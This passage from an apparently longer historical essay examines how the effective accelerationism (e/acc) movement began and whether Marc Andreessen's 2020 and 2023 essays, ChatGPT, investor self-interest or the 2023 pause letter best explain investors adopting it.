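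E/acc's founders gave other origins for the movement, and neither mentioned "It's Time to Build". Asked how it had begun, Jezos talked about physics, nihilism and friends he had made on Twitter. Bayeslord named a 2019 paper by Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he read as a proposal for world government and constant surveillance. Bostrom argued that humanity might need both if some future technology made destruction easy enough, but left open whether any would. Sam Bankman-Fried's growing political influence also alarmed Bayeslord.

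Enthusiasm for building also had sources other than the 2020 essay. Asparouhova traces the wider mood to Tyler Cowen's 2011 book on stagnation and to a 2019 article in which he and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new science of progress. She mentions Andreessen's 2011 essay on software as an example of the vaguer optimism she thinks the industry has outgrown. She doesn't credit his 2020 or 2023 essay with e/acc's rise.

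### Other reasons investors might have joined

Ben's Bites dates the movement's success to months when the June essay could have caused it, but several other events at about the same time could have caused it too.

E/acc existed for six months before ChatGPT without attracting much notice from investors. ChatGPT then turned AI from a specialist subject into the industry's main one. Bayeslord thought that e/acc's beliefs were "already there in a lot of people" and that the founders had only given them a label. If so, investors needed an occasion to adopt the label more than an argument for it, and ChatGPT provided that occasion for anybody who worked in technology.

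Investors may also have taken up effective accelerationism for financial reasons. Venture funding had fallen steeply from its peak, and AI had become the industry's best hope. Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) notes that many of the movement's supporters are investors and founders who stand to gain from it. Asparouhova answers that many of the people who took it up didn't work in AI. But by 2023 the line between AI and the rest of the software industry was already blurred. Two of the supporters she names co-founded Notion and Intercom, software companies that had both launched AI products early that year. Self-interest explains why investors liked the idea of acceleration, though not why they chose such an odd name for it. Self-interest would also have made them receptive to Andreessen's essay, so both explanations can be partly right.

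Asparouhova explains e/acc as a reaction. The pause letter of March 2023 and the statement on extinction in May came partly from people who built AI themselves, and she thinks their fellow technologists found this timidity strange and disheartening. She also cites the longer public backlash against technology companies after the 2016 election. Her account fits Lonsdale's reasons well but doesn't explain Andreessen's interest, because he had talked with the founders and recommended their podcast before the letter came out.

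The influence may also have run from e/acc to Andreessen, and there is better evidence of contact in that direction. He heard the founders' case directly, asked whether he qualified as e/acc, and published his most combative essay three months later. But most of the essay's content was older. He had argued that AI was harmless software in 2021, and he discussed how fear of new technologies leads to regulation in November 2022. He also talked at length about Lenin, Marx and the psychology of fear in the March conversation, so he may have contributed as many ideas as he took away. E/acc may have encouraged his hostility to AI safety researchers, whom its founders had attacked for longer, but it is unclear from the transcript whether he was already hostile to them.

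A dated count of the profiles that carried the tag would help distinguish between these explanations. A jump in the week after 6 June 2023 would suggest that the essay was important, a jump in late March would point to the pause letter, and a steady rise from the previous winter would point to ChatGPT. The press reports are too imprecise to show which of these happened, and they mostly covered famous people, so they would have missed any investors who joined quietly beforehand.

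The 2023 essay probably made it easier for investors to support e/acc in public, and it may have introduced some of them to the case for developing AI quickly. The 2020 essay seems to have contributed less, since e/acc's founders drew on other sources and three years passed before investors took up their label.

### How later accounts tell it

Later writers disagree about Andreessen's place in the history of effective accelerationism. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, wrote that Andreessen had inspired the subculture. He can't have inspired its beginnings, although some Europeans may have first heard of it through him. *Mother Jones* correctly traces the movement from a few anonymous accounts in 2022 to its culmination in Andreessen's manifesto.

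404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, a hostile article written after Trump's return to office, describes Andreessen in October 2023 as "only formalizing and articulating" a position that technology executives and Twitter jokers already held. This view fits the dates best, but it understates how useful a famous investor was to a movement that began with anonymous accounts.

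Andreessen later discussed effective accelerationism (e/acc) in more depth than he had in his June 2023 essay. In August 2025 a16z re-released an interview with him, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). According to the firm's summary, the interview covers e/acc's "thermodynamic roots", and Andreessen explains why people should think of AI as code.
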